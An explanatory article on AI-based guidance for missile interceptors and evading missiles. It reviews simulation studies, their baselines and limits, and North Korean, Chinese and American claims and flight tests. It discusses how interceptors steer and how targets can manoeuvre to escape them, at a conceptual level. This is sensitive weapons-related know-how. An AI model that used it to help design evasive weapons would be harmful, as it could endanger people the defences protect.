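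Even with perfect measurements, an interceptor can turn only so hard. Its fins have less effect at low speed or in the thin air at high altitude, and once its motor has burned out, hard turns use up speed that it cannot replace. If the formula gives a turn of 30 g but the missile can reach only 20 g, it turns at 20 g and some of the error remains.

Plain proportional navigation responds only to drift that has already appeared, so against a target that keeps turning, the missile stays slightly behind and the acceleration commanded grows towards the end of the flight. *Terminal Guidance Laws* (Evduzen, 2026), a survey of steering methods, describes a variant that also uses an estimate of the target's acceleration. This removes much of the lag when the estimate is good, but errors in the estimate directly cause errors in the steering.

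The remaining limit is time. As the interceptor gets closer, it can locate the target more accurately, but it has less time to correct its course. An angular error that amounts to 10 metres at a range of 10 kilometres amounts to only one metre at a range of one kilometre. At a constant closing speed, however, the interceptor then has only a tenth of the time left. Because the distance it can move sideways depends on the square of that time, the same turn shifts its path by only a hundredth as much.

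### Pursuit and evasion as a game

A target trying to escape may choose its turns according to what its pursuer does, and the pursuer can take that into account. In a 1951 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the mathematician Rufus Isaacs posed the problem as a game in which a driver tries to run over a pedestrian. The car is much faster, but the pedestrian can change direction far more sharply. Both move continuously rather than in alternate moves, and neither tires. Isaacs asked what conditions guarantee that the driver catches the pedestrian, and what conditions let the pedestrian dodge for ever.

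Mathematicians call this a differential game. Its solution, where one exists, is a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing strategy alone. An interceptor that follows its half of the solution is guaranteed a minimum result, whatever the target does. Evduzen contrasts this with the older steering rules, which treat the target as passive or as a disturbance of limited size rather than as "an intelligent adversary that optimizes its own evasion".

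Such a guarantee is valuable but cautious, because an interceptor that prepares for a perfect opponent may pass up an easier hit on a target flying a simple weave. The simplest forms of the theory also assume that each player can see the other and knows its capabilities. A real interceptor has only noisy estimates. Many attacking missiles cannot detect an interceptor at all, so their designers or planners have in effect chosen all their manoeuvres in advance.

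Unlike the pedestrian, who only has to avoid the driver, an attacking missile must also reach its target. If it avoids every interceptor but then falls into the sea, the defenders have still succeeded. This limits which turns make sense, because each one slows the missile and may take it away from its target.

Evduzen notes that an exact solution is possible only in special cases. A realistic engagement involves the position, speed and direction of both missiles in three dimensions, and each added quantity makes the equation that describes the best play harder to solve. This is one reason for engineers to try reinforcement learning, which may find a good strategy that nobody could have derived on paper, though without the guarantee that an exact solution provides.

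### What a learned system might add

A neural network might detect a manoeuvre sooner than a conventional filter. The start of a turn may show up as small changes in several measurements at once, each too slight to mean much alone, and a network trained on many simulated flights could learn to recognise the combination. The potential gain is large because the distance the target shifts grows with the square of the delay. If the delay fell from half a second to a quarter, the 5 g target would have shifted by about 1.5 metres instead of 6. But a network can't detect the first moments of a turn if noise completely hides them in the measurements.

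Machine learning might also help to predict what a target missile will do next. The missile's speed, its airframe and the need to reach its destination limit its options. If missiles of one type tend to follow similar paths, a network trained on earlier flights could give more weight to the more likely paths. This works only while the opponent's missiles keep behaving the same way. If a software update changed their behaviour, an interceptor that acted on a confident but wrong prediction might miss by more than one using plain proportional navigation, which predicts very little.

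A trained network also responds faster than a computer that tries to solve a pursuit game from scratch several times a second. The slow computation happens during training, so in flight the network only has to run through a fixed amount of arithmetic. It is still slower than proportional navigation, which needs only a couple of multiplications, so its speed is an advantage only if engineers want a more complicated response than proportional navigation can give.

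According to Evduzen, a common approach is to keep a classical steering rule and let a learned program adjust its output. This retains some of the reliability of a well-understood method. Engineers can prove a good deal about proportional navigation, at least in idealised conditions, whereas their confidence in a neural network rests mostly on test results.

Better software might help an interceptor that could have reached its target but missed because it turned late or the wrong way. It cannot help if the target has moved out of physical reach, given the interceptor's fin size and the time left. Researchers have relied mostly on simulation to study how often interceptors miss targets they could have reached.

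### What an attacking missile would need to detect an interceptor

An interceptor with a seeker can track its target, but an attacking missile often has no such sensor because it is flying to a fixed location. It can navigate inertially, using instruments that measure its own motion. Accelerometers measure changes in its speed or direction. A computer adds up these accelerations over time to get the missile's velocity, then adds up the velocities to get the distance travelled. Gyroscopes track the missile's orientation.

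Small errors build up in inertial navigation during the flight, so many missiles use satellite signals to correct their estimated position. 38 North reports that the KN-23 wreckage contained an inertial unit updated by satellite navigation. The inertial unit and the satellite receiver track only the missile's own position, so neither can detect an interceptor.

A missile could learn about an interceptor from an onboard sensor facing the direction interceptors come from, or from a radio link to a radar or aircraft that can see the engagement. A simple receiver could pick up an air-defence radar's signals, but these would not necessarily show where an interceptor was, or even that anyone had launched one.

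An onboard sensor uses electrical power and adds weight and bulk that designers could otherwise devote to fuel or a larger warhead. At hypersonic speeds, the heat around the missile can interfere with both sensors and radio links. The sensor would also have to detect a small, fast-approaching interceptor. If the missile and interceptor are closing at 3 kilometres a second and the sensor detects the interceptor 15 kilometres away, they will meet five seconds later.

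Within that time, a program would have to distinguish the interceptor from debris, estimate its course from noisy measurements, and command a turn that still lets the missile reach its target. The attacking missile would face the same noise, delay and limits on turning as the interceptor. AI could help process the data, but only if the missile had a sensor or a link to supply it.

All of this is physically possible. Many military aircraft carry sensors that warn of approaching missiles, and the crew or an automatic system responds. But expensive equipment is easier to justify on an aircraft, which carries people and is meant to fly again, than on a missile, which flies once. A missile's designers have to decide whether the ability to react is worth the cost when they could program some turns in advance.

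### Preset and reactive manoeuvres

FAS divides flight paths into preset and variable ones. A preset path follows a plan that cannot change after launch, though the plan may have several phases. One FAS example is a torpedo that runs straight towards an area and then circles in search of a ship. A variable path depends on what happens during the flight, as when a homing missile follows a turning aircraft. Under this division, a missile programmed before launch to swerve twice on its way to a city follows a preset path, even if the path looks erratic on radar.

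A missile on a preset path still makes corrections. If wind pushes it sideways, its instruments detect the movement and the missile steers back. Some cruise missiles also check their position against the ground. A radar altimeter measures the height of the land below, the computer compares these heights with a stored map, and the missile turns back to its planned track. So when a manufacturer or a government announces that a missile corrected its course in flight, the missile may have detected and responded to an interceptor, or it may have been responding to wind, a navigation error or a moving target.

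Preset manoeuvres are attractive because the defenders do not know the plan. A turn planned the day before can surprise a Patriot crew as much as one that a computer chose a second earlier. This differs from the unpredictability that troubles lawyers, because the people launching the missile can know its intended path in detail and check beforehand that it has enough speed to complete it.

FAS points out that a self-contained system is also hard to jam because it neither sends nor receives signals. A missile that uses satellite navigation is easier to jam, but it can fall back on its inertial instruments if it loses the signal.

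The disadvantage of a preset manoeuvre is that it happens whether or not an interceptor is near, so it may be wasted. It also slows the missile, which could make it easier to intercept in the last part of its flight, as 38 North notes. A missile that could detect interceptors might save its speed until it needed to turn. That is the strongest argument for a reactive missile, but the benefit has to outweigh the cost of the sensor and the risk of a mistaken response.

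Manoeuvring alone is poor evidence that a missile is reacting to anything. In test flights between 2019 and 2022, the KN-23 flew paths that no purely ballistic missile could have followed, though no enemy was trying to shoot it down. A 38 North analyst used a computer model of the missile to reproduce the reported flights with manoeuvres that extended its range or tipped it steeply down towards the target. None of these required the simulated missile to detect an interceptor. Some manoeuvres that make a missile hard to intercept may be mainly for purposes other than evasion.

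A little evidence from the war in Ukraine suggests that the missile follows a path chosen before launch. In May 2024 the office of Ukraine's prosecutor general reported that about half of the North Korean missiles launched over the previous winter had "lost their programmed trajectories" and exploded in the air, according to 38 North's *The KN-23 Goes to War* (2026). The phrase fits a preset path, but the prosecutors were describing failures, not analysing guidance software. According to the article, information about the missile's use is also limited and comes from few sources. This evidence does not show that all manoeuvring missiles work the same way.

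Wreckage containing a sensor suited to detecting interceptors would be better evidence that a missile reacts to them. So would many radar tracks in which missiles of one type swerved only when an interceptor approached.

Government claims about AI also call for caution. Aviation Week's *North Korea Claims 'AI-Enabled' Hypersonic Missile Capability* (2026) reports that North Korea says it has demonstrated a missile that uses AI to alter its path at low altitude. *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense* (Yi, 2026) notes that the country's claims about its missiles remain unverified. Even if this claim is true, it does not show that the missile has any information about an interceptor, because a program could alter the path to correct a navigation error or improve the approach to the target.

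## What simulations of AI guidance have shown

In published simulations, interceptors with learned software have hit manoeuvring targets more often than interceptors with conventional software, sometimes by a wide margin. A learned program has also helped a simulated fighter aircraft escape missiles. But in most of these studies the opponent could not adapt, and the simulation often supplied information that a real missile would have to work out.

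To simulate an engagement, a computer moves the pursuer and its target forward by a tiny fraction of a second, calculates what the seeker would measure, adds random errors and passes the result to the guidance software. It then applies the software's commands and repeats the cycle until the pursuer hits the target or flies past it. Researchers run thousands of these simulations from different starting positions and count the hits.

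### Interceptors with learned software

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Arizona published two papers on simulations of the last part of a high-altitude interception. The target starts at 3 to 4 kilometres a second. The interceptor scores a hit only if it passes within 25 centimetres of the target, so it has to collide with it, as a PAC-3 does.

In *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, Gaudet (2026) kept proportional navigation as the rule for how hard the interceptor should turn, but used a learned program to move the fins to produce that turn. Gaudet compared this program with a standard autopilot, the type most current interceptors of this shape use, and with a hybrid in which a learned program keeps adjusting the standard autopilot's settings. The table gives the percentage of hits in 5,000 simulated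 engagements for each case.

| Simulated conditions | Standard autopilot | Hybrid | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor distortion, no evasion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Slight sensor distortion, evading target | 70 | 80 | 95 |
| Slight distortion, target able to turn twice as hard | 52 | 53 | 83 |
| Slight distortion, target weaving once a second | 24 | 30 | 88 |
| Ten times the distortion, evading target | 11 | 15 | 27 |

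Learning made no difference in ideal conditions, but it helped when the target dodged and the sensor gave slightly false readings. These false readings come from the dome over the seeker, which bends incoming signals by an amount that depends on their angle. When the interceptor turns, the bending changes and the target seems to move. The interceptor then turns to follow this false movement, and that turn changes the bending again. The learned program handled this better than the other two, but with a poor enough dome it still missed almost three-quarters of the time.

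Gaudet attributes part of the advantage to the learned program producing the commanded turn sooner. This shortens one of the delays that let a manoeuvring target escape, and would help explain why the gap is so large against a weaving target.

According to Gaudet, about 2.5 interceptors with the standard autopilot would match one with the learned program. If each standard interceptor misses 30 per cent of the time, the chance that 2.5 of them all miss is 0.3 to the power of 2.5, or about 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that misses are independent. If interceptors of one type share a weakness against a certain weave, firing more of them helps less than calculated.

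The 95 per cent figure also depends on the simulator giving all three systems the target's true velocity relative to the interceptor. Gaudet did this to compare the control systems without errors from other sources, but a real interceptor has to estimate this velocity from noisy measurements.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase*, Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro (2026) trained a program to estimate a target's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes. A tracking filter built on the assumption that the target will hold its present turn falls behind whenever the turn tightens, eases or reverses. The program estimated the jerk from the filter's recent errors, and the researchers left the rest of the filter as it was. They ran 5,000 simulated engagements for each case against targets that wove smoothly or changed direction abruptly.

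The interceptor hit 91 per cent of the time when it was given the true velocity. When it had to estimate the velocity, it hit 40 per cent of the time with a standard filter, 47 per cent with a more elaborate filter that runs several assumptions about the target in parallel, and 62 per cent with the learned estimate. Learning therefore recovered 22 of the 51 percentage points lost with the standard filter. The two papers use somewhat different starting conditions, so we can't simply subtract this loss from the other paper's 95 per cent, but that 95 per cent is clearly not the chance that a complete missile would hit.

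Gaudet and colleagues also tested sensor errors and evasion separately. With the learned estimate, the interceptor hit 86 per cent of targets when the sensors had errors but the targets did not dodge, and 79 per cent when the targets dodged but the sensors were perfect. With neither problem, it hit every target, whichever of the three filters it used.

### How much depends on the comparison

Researchers judge new guidance software by whether it outperforms an older method, called the baseline. A weak baseline can make an ordinary improvement look dramatic.

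In *Kill-Probability-Maximization Guidance* (2026), Mudrik and Oshman of the Technion in Israel achieved large gains without machine learning by changing a classical guidance rule so that it maximises the chance of a kill. Guidance rules usually try to minimise the miss distance, which is not quite the right goal for an interceptor with an explosive warhead. If the warhead is deadly out to about nine metres, cutting a miss from eight metres to seven gains almost nothing, while cutting it from ten to nine may decide whether the target survives.

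The change matters because the interceptor is never certain where its target is. Its computer keeps a large set of guesses about the target's position and movement. In one worked example with 1,000 guesses, 980 allow a direct hit, 16 lead to a miss on one side and four lead to a miss on the other. A rule that minimises miss distance gives more weight to the 16. But all 16 misses would be close enough for the warhead to destroy the target, while two of the other four would be too far away. Under the new rule, the interceptor therefore turns hard to deal with the four.

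The researchers simulated a ballistic target that reverses its turn once. In 1,000 engagements with a medium-sized warhead, with the reversal timed to be hardest for the interceptor, the kill rate rose from 53 to 89 per cent. With a warhead that has to pass within about half a metre of the target, it rose only from 34 to 47 per cent. An interceptor such as the PAC-3 would therefore gain less, because it has little margin for error.

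The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Mudrik and Oshman applied the same change to another classical rule, one designed to cope with delays in tracking the target. Against the same target and with the same medium warhead, this rule scored 86 per cent without the change and 93 per cent with it, a gain of seven percentage points, compared with 36 for the other baseline. But this rule never destroyed the target when the interceptor needed a near-direct hit, so neither baseline is stronger for every interceptor.

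These engagements are two-dimensional, and the interceptor knows both speeds, the limit on the target's turns and the set of manoeuvres it may use. These conditions are much simpler than those of intercepting an unfamiliar missile over Kyiv. The result still helps in judging claims for AI, because it shows how much room for improvement the older mathematics left.

The choice of sensor can also weaken a baseline. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) simulated a small winged drone that hunts other drones with a single camera fixed in its nose. In 48,384 engagements of increasing difficulty, their learned program generally did better than proportional navigation and than pure pursuit, which keeps the interceptor pointed at the target. Missiles that use proportional navigation traditionally have a seeker that swivels to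 follow the target, whereas a fixed camera can lose sight of the target when the drone turns to aim ahead of it.

The researchers therefore repeated the test with a perfect wide-angle camera. At the hardest levels, the two classical rules with this camera matched or slightly beat the learned program with the ordinary one. The learned program did better still with the perfect camera. So it steered well, but some of its original lead came from coping with a camera that did not suit the classical rules.

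### When the opponent learns as well

In *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025) used a learned program to fly the target instead of the missile. The target was a simulated F-16 fighter, chased by a missile using proportional navigation. The aircraft detected the missile 5 to 15 kilometres away, coming from any direction. The program first turned the aircraft away to flee, then manoeuvred violently when the missile got close, forcing it to turn almost as hard as it could.

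The F-16 escaped in 81 per cent of trials, compared with 34 per cent using an earlier learned method and 3 per cent using a steep turn. The steep turn is a weak baseline because the simulated aircraft just keeps turning, while a pilot could adjust to what the missile did. Niu and colleagues had to adapt the earlier method, which was designed for flight in two dimensions.

They also assumed that the aircraft knows the missile's position and velocity. The missile kept a constant speed even in hard turns, which made the test harder than reality in that respect, but the missile never changed its tactics. The result also does not transfer easily to an attacking missile, which has to reach its target and may be unable to detect an interceptor.

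The work from Arizona seems to show that a learned interceptor usually hits, and the work from Harbin that a learned target usually escapes. Both can be true because the vehicles differ and only one side could learn in each study. The Arizona targets manoeuvred at random and did not respond to the interceptor. Gaudet and colleagues warn that future weapons may vary their turns in response to an interceptor, but they did not simulate such a weapon.

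In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained two simulated drones of equal agility against each other, one carrying a net and the other trying to avoid it. They then ran 10,000 engagements for each pairing of learned and conventional drones. In an arena 40 metres across, the learned pursuer caught the learned evader 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent for a version of proportional navigation and 24.6 per cent for pure pursuit.

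Against a hovering drone, the two classical methods succeeded in 97.5 and 100 per cent of engagements, and the learned pursuer in only 20.7 per cent. The learned pursuer had become good at catching evasive opponents, but the researchers suggest that it had probably never met a stationary target, because its training partner was always trying to get away.

The learned pursuer's advantage over pure pursuit also came partly from the arena's boundaries, which it had trained to avoid and pure pursuit ignored. When pure pursuit chased the learned evader, the pursuer hit the ground or left the permitted area in nearly three-quarters of engagements. An interceptor in open sky would not be confined to such an area.

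Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, found that more training against a learning opponent can make a program worse against other opponents. They measured how much of the time a pursuing drone kept an evading drone in view. In two training runs, this share rose from 16 per cent to 91 and 79 per cent against the evader the pursuer was currently training with. Against a fixed copy of an earlier evader, it peaked at 73 and 71 per cent, then fell to 54 and 43 per cent. The evader had also become easier for a simple scripted pursuer to keep in view, so some of the pursuer's apparent progress may have come from the evader getting worse.

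A possible remedy is to keep old opponents and train against a mixture of them. Tang and colleagues tried two versions of this, and neither did as well on average as the same amount of training against only the latest opponent, though they ran each method only twice. No fixed training method seems to guarantee that a program will be ready for whichever tactic it meets next.

### Outside the training conditions

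Learned software can work in situations it was not trained on. Gaudet tested the learned autopilot against a weave whose rhythm varied unpredictably, which was not part of its training. It hit 92 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the standard autopilot. Against another unfamiliar manoeuvre, a series of abrupt reversals, it hit 70 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the standard autopilot. When Niu and colleagues gave the pursuing missile a guidance rule that their program had not trained against, the F-16's escape rate fell only from 81 to 76 per cent.

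However, when the target made a sudden turn and held it, the learned jerk estimate did worse than the standard filter, scoring 72 per cent against the filter's 83. Like the hovering drone, this was a fairly simple target that the training had not included. Gaudet and colleagues suggest that adding it to the training would help, though it might worsen performance against harder manoeuvres.

The drone interceptor had trouble with fast targets and with targets it was not chasing from behind. In training, its targets flew at up to 12 metres a second along each axis. Against targets flying at 20 metres a second, it succeeded in 70.2 per cent of engagements, compared with 91.8 per cent for pure pursuit. The training had also consisted mainly of chases from behind. In a separate test, the success rate fell from 83 per cent in a tail chase to 47 per cent when the target approached at 45 degrees.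 Van Hamersveld and colleagues also saw the interceptor fly erratically when the estimated distance to the target was far beyond any in training.

In all these tests the researchers chose the unfamiliar conditions. An opponent would look for the conditions that work best against the interceptor, and a defender could not infer the interceptor's success rate in those conditions from an average over randomly chosen manoeuvres.

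### From a simulated hit to a working weapon

Thousands of runs make a result precise, but only as a description of the simulator. For a 95 per cent hit rate over 5,000 runs, the usual margin for chance variation is:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.006

This is about 0.6 of a percentage point either way. More runs would narrow that margin, but they would not correct any errors in the simulator's model of the dome or the target.

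Such errors can go unnoticed. Van Hamersveld and colleagues discovered after their real flights that the training simulator had mixed up two ways of measuring acceleration, which made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The program performed only slightly worse in the corrected simulator. They had varied the simulated aircraft's properties during training so that the program would not depend on one exact model, and they see its success as evidence that this variation worked. The mistake may also have helped by making the task harder. A program trained where turning was too easy might have attempted turns that a real aircraft could not complete.

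The simulation also left out birds and other aircraft that the camera might mistake for a target, and in one real flight the drone chased something of this kind. The team trained more than 120 programs, with varying success, and reported on the one that had intercepted targets in real flight. This was reasonable for a study of whether such a program can work at all, but it gives little evidence of how often the method produces a good one.

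Simulations usually start late in an engagement. In the Arizona studies, the interceptor has already been launched, flown to the right area and found its target. If, for illustration, nine in ten interceptors got that far, a 95 per cent hit rate in the final phase would become about 86 per cent overall, and a 62 per cent rate would become about 56 per cent. Each study also simulates one pursuer and one target, while a real defence may have to handle many missiles at once.

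Armed forces also have to rely on simulation. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, notes that safety, security, cost and logistics limit live tests, so it wants simulations to be rigorously accredited, meaning formally judged good enough for a particular use. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it warns that opponents are developing missiles faster than the United States can develop test targets and computer models to represent them. It also lists the lack of an accredited model for Patriot, which has been in service for decades, as a significant gap. A university simulation of an unbuilt interceptor deserves at least as much caution as simulations of Patriot.

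Conventional software has this problem too. Engineers can prove that a standard autopilot is stable, but Gaudet points out that the proof applies to a simplified model of the missile. At hypersonic speeds, heat deforms the airframe and air flows around it in ways that are hard to model, so the standard autopilot also needs extensive simulation before a flight test. Gaudet's hybrid is a compromise, because engineers could limit how far the learned program may adjust the autopilot and then certify the missile much as they do now. In the simulation with slight sensor distortion and an evading target, the hybrid hit 80 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the fully learned program, but the hybrid's adjustments were not limited in that test.

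## Flight tests and government claims

A real flight can expose mistakes that don't show up in a simulator, but outsiders learn only what the people in charge release. For weapons with AI on board, the released information ranges from one sentence in a North Korean statement to a Dutch study that describes both failed and successful attempts.

### North Korea's launch of 3 October 2026

Early on 3 October 2026, North Korea launched a missile from the Wonsan area on its east coast into the sea between Korea and Japan. That evening Kim Yo Jong, the sister of leader Kim Jong Un, issued a statement. According to The Korea Times' *NK leader's sister says intermediate-range strategic missile was launched during firing drill* (2026), she said the missile could change its path at low altitude and that North Korea had introduced artificial intelligence into it. She concluded that there was "no way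 to avoid this attack".

New Vision's *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (2026), an AFP news agency story, reports that the missile used AI to adjust its trajectory. But Kim, at least in translation, mentioned the ability to change path and the introduction of AI side by side, without saying that one depended on the other. The Russian translation in *Нет способа избежать удара* (2026), from the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, also puts them side by side. The connection may have been clearer in Korean, but the published words would also fit a missile that follows a preset path and uses AI for something else.

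The statement also says that North Korea's missile administration told Kim Jong Un its staff could set at least four flight modes, depending on the purpose and the target. If people choose the mode before launch, the path is preset.

Pyongyang has not explained what the AI does. In *ИИ добрался до баллистических ракет. Пока верить приходится Пхеньяну*, an article on a Russian computer-security site, Antipov (2026) notes that the type of algorithm, the sensors, the computer and the degree of autonomy are all undisclosed. The AI itself would be changing the missile's course in flight only if it steers in real time. Without those details, Antipov writes, nobody can tell whether it does that, helps to choose a preset mode or does some narrower job.

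### The dispute over range and interception

North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, said the next day that the missile had hit a target at sea about 1,000 kilometres away. Yi reports that South Korea's military estimated the flight at more than 700 kilometres and Japan estimated it at about 680.

Kim Yo Jong had already offered an explanation for the low foreign figures. According to Российская газета, she claimed that whenever North Korea used a "wave-like" flight mode, its enemies lost track of the missile after the first skip, the point where it stops descending and climbs again, and then had to calculate the rest of the flight.

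This is physically possible. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying objects from distant radars. If a computer lost track of a missile as it levelled out, and assumed an ordinary ballistic fall from there, it would place the splashdown too close to the launch site. But there would be the same gap if North Korea had exaggerated the distance. Antipov reports that South Korea's defence ministry said its forces detected the launch immediately and kept tracking the missile. Japan's figure seems to support South Korea's, though less strongly than a fully independent measurement would, because South Korea shares missile intelligence with Japan and the United States.

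KCNA also published the coordinates of the impact. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification in Seoul told AFP that the coordinates were precise to about 30 centimetres and showed Kim Jong Un's confidence. That figure is the precision of the published coordinates and does not show how close the missile came to them. If the Japanese estimate is right, the missile fell more than 300 kilometres short of the place KCNA named.

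Even if Pyongyang is right about the range and the foreign radars did lose track of the missile, this would be good evidence that it manoeuvred, but not that it used AI.

Seoul rejected the statement that nobody could avoid such an attack. Its defence ministry assessed the missile as "well within the detection and interception capabilities" of South Korean and American defences, according to New Vision. Neither claim is based on an attempt to shoot the missile down. South Korea has a reason to reassure its public, and its military often accuses the North of exaggerating, as Euronews' *North Korea fires intermediate-range missile, claiming evasive flight and AI features* (2026) notes. Still, Seoul's claim is easier to believe because it is only that the allies could have intercepted this one missile. Kim's claim that no defence could work is much broader, and very hard to establish without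 testing the missile against any defences.

One can doubt the AI and still take the missile seriously. Panda (2026), in *How North Korea’s newest ‘hypersonic’ missile could foil adversary defenses*, calls the launch apparently the country's most significant reveal of a strategic weapon since an intercontinental missile in 2025, and thinks it may add another manoeuvring weapon to the arsenal. An expert at the Korea Institute for Military Affairs in Seoul was more cautious, saying in a Hungarian newspaper report, Népszava's *Hiperszonikus rakétával kísérletezett Észak-Korea, a mesterséges intelligenciát is bevetették* (2026), that it was too early for reliable conclusions and that AI in ballistic missiles and drones is not unusual in itself. On this view, foreign armies could learn very little from Kim's statement even if it is literally true.

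### Earlier North Korean claims

The October statement was at least North Korea's third claim of the year about AI in a missile. In February Kim Jong Un said that the launch system for the KN-25, a short-range missile, "incorporates AI technology and compound guidance". In May North Korea tested cruise missiles that it said had AI-assisted guidance.

After a test of the KN-25 in January, North Korean state media described a "self-steered" guidance system that could disregard outside intervention. 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026) suggests that this is a purely inertial system, which does not use satellite signals and so cannot be misdirected by jamming them. The phrase may therefore describe ordinary guidance rather than a missile that makes its own decisions. An inertially guided missile would probably be less accurate than one with satellite guidance, especially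 at the ranges of more than 350 kilometres that North Korea reported for its tests.

A seeker in the nose could restore some of that accuracy, but analysts have seen no sign of one on a KN-25. 38 North therefore says the AI could help with targeting on board the launch vehicle, be part of the software for a seeker that nobody has yet seen, or be propaganda. If the AI is in the launch vehicle, it may have no influence on the missile after launch.

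Outsiders have also doubted North Korea's claims about manoeuvring, separately from its claims about AI. In October 2025 a senior American defence official told The Washington Times (2025) that US intelligence agencies were sceptical of North Korea's claim to have built very fast manoeuvring missiles. That was a year before the Wonsan launch and concerned an earlier test, so it does not establish what flew in 2026. It is a reason not to assume the most impressive capability where the October 2026 statement lacks detail.

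People presumably chose the target, since KCNA described a fixed point at sea. It is unknown whether a machine chose any part of the course.

### A Chinese proposal for avoiding interceptors

The first Chinese example is a university paper, not a flight test. In 2022, four researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics proposed using reinforcement learning to train a neural network to help a hypersonic glide vehicle avoid interceptors and still reach its target. A person would choose the target and the network would choose part of the course, much like the dodging missile that the American directive would class as semi-autonomous.

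Osborn (2026) finds it unclear whether China has put any such technology into a weapon, and recommends scepticism. The paper, *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, was written for the China Aerospace Studies Institute at the US Air Force's Air University.

China has glide vehicles that manoeuvre. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military describes the DF-17, a missile that carries such a vehicle, as deployed after several successful tests. But as Osborn points out, engineers typically program a glide vehicle's manoeuvres before flight, so a DF-17 would be expected to weave in a test even without the Nanjing research.

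The main public hint of a connection is a September 2025 article in the Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, which credits the DF-17 with a "stronger defense penetrating capability". Osborn thinks this could refer to the kind of guidance that the Nanjing researchers proposed, but also that the newspaper may be exaggerating. Even if the claim is accurate, the hint is weak, because the phrase could also describe a glide vehicle with entirely preset manoeuvres. The passage Osborn quotes does not mention AI, and it lists the missile's qualities after recalling its debut at a parade in 2019, three years before the Nanjing paper.

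Osborn also doubts that neural networks are reliable enough, arguing that an AI system is typically only as good as its database and struggles with anything nobody has labelled for it. This criticism fits image-recognition programs better than the Nanjing proposal, which uses reinforcement learning. As a passage Osborn quotes from the Nanjing paper explains, that method does not depend on labelled data. But a network trained against simulated interceptors may still behave badly against a real interceptor that flies differently, just as learned programs in published simulations sometimes failed against targets left out of their training.

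The designers could hardly avoid this problem, because some of the interceptors do not exist yet. The United States is still developing its Glide Phase Interceptor, a missile meant to hit glide vehicles before their final dive. Officials first expected it in the 2030s, and Osborn thinks it could arrive as early as 2029. Chinese engineers who wanted to train a network against it would have to guess how it will fly. The Nanjing paper doesn't specify what kinds of defensive system its interceptors would come from, so it is unclear how far the proposal accounts for real American plans.

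Osborn adds that defenders could respond by feeding the network misleading information, following the vehicle with several satellites at once, or putting neural networks into their own interceptors. The evasion might therefore fail, but that is not evidence that China has left it out of its missiles, since armies sometimes field equipment that works poorly.

The public evidence shows only that Chinese researchers have studied the idea. China would have good reason to keep a working system secret, so the lack of a published test is only weak evidence that none exists. Evidence of a sensor or data link suited to detecting interceptors would make a working system more likely, but Osborn reports that little is publicly known about how such vehicles are guided.

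Osborn compares the Nanjing network to Golden Horde, an American research project on bombs that exchange data in flight, because both seem to rely on advanced computing inside the weapon. But they differ in autonomy. The Nanjing network would change the route to a fixed target, whereas bombs that respond together to moving or changing targets come closer to deciding what to attack, depending on how tightly people define the targets beforehand.

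### The X-62's 27 intercepts

More detail is available on American tests of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight software. It flew in the first dogfight between a human pilot and an AI, under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI programs later flew the aircraft through 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights in April 2026.

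An intercept here means flying to meet another aircraft, not shooting it down. The X-62 carried an infrared sensor in a pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft. Kohler, writing for the Air Force in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, says the AI used the sensor's readings to work out where to go and directed the X-62 there in real time.

The live sensor made this more than another simulation. In several of the simulated studies, the AI received its target's true position or velocity. Here it had to cope with whatever data the pod delivered over the Californian desert, along with real wind and a real airframe. A photograph in D'Urso's article shows two of the people involved, Rachel Kinard, the school's research director, and Lieutenant Colonel Philip Downing, who commands a flight test squadron, leaving for one of the missions on 16 April.

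The number 27 says less than it seems to. It counts the intercepts that the AI carried out, but a success rate also requires the number of attempts. Suppose, generously, that there were no failures. If the true chance of failure on each attempt was p, the chance of 27 successes in a row would be:

(1 − p)²⁷

The probability of a perfect record over 27 attempts falls to 5 per cent when the failure rate, p, is about 0.105, so such a record would not rule out a system that fails about one time in ten. The calculation is valid only if the attempts were independent and equally difficult. Difficulty depends a good deal on how hard the targets turned and how far away they started, and neither the count nor Kohler's description includes those details.

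Both organisations behind the announcement have something to promote. Lockheed Martin makes the sensor pod and announced that its own AI had flown the intercepts. Kohler works in Air Force public affairs and writes that the tests prove the aircraft's suitability for experiments "at the speed of relevance". Still, a company has less freedom to choose what counts as success in a joint test, where the Air Force provides the aircraft and test crews, than in a demonstration it runs alone.

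The software Kohler describes chose the X-62's course to a target but did not decide which aircraft to target. A second set of tests in the same month examined rules that stop an AI from taking the aircraft beyond limits its users set. Such rules can keep an aircraft out of a forbidden area, but they do not by themselves help it tell an enemy from an airliner in the area where it is allowed to fly.

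### The Delft drone against a real target

Van Hamersveld and colleagues at Delft University of Technology give the fullest account of success and failure. They flew the camera-guided drone program they had trained in simulation at Valkenburg, a former air base in the Netherlands. Their aircraft weighed just under three kilograms and had a wingspan of about 1.7 metres. The program's neural network controlled the throttle and control surfaces directly, without a conventional autopilot.

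At first the researchers struggled to get results they could interpret. People had to line the interceptor up with the other aircraft before the network took over, and the software that detected drones in the camera image worked less well than the researchers had hoped. It had particular trouble detecting winged drones from behind, where they show only a thin outline, and drones against a cluttered background. When an attempt failed, the team could not tell whether the network had steered badly or the detection software had missed the target.

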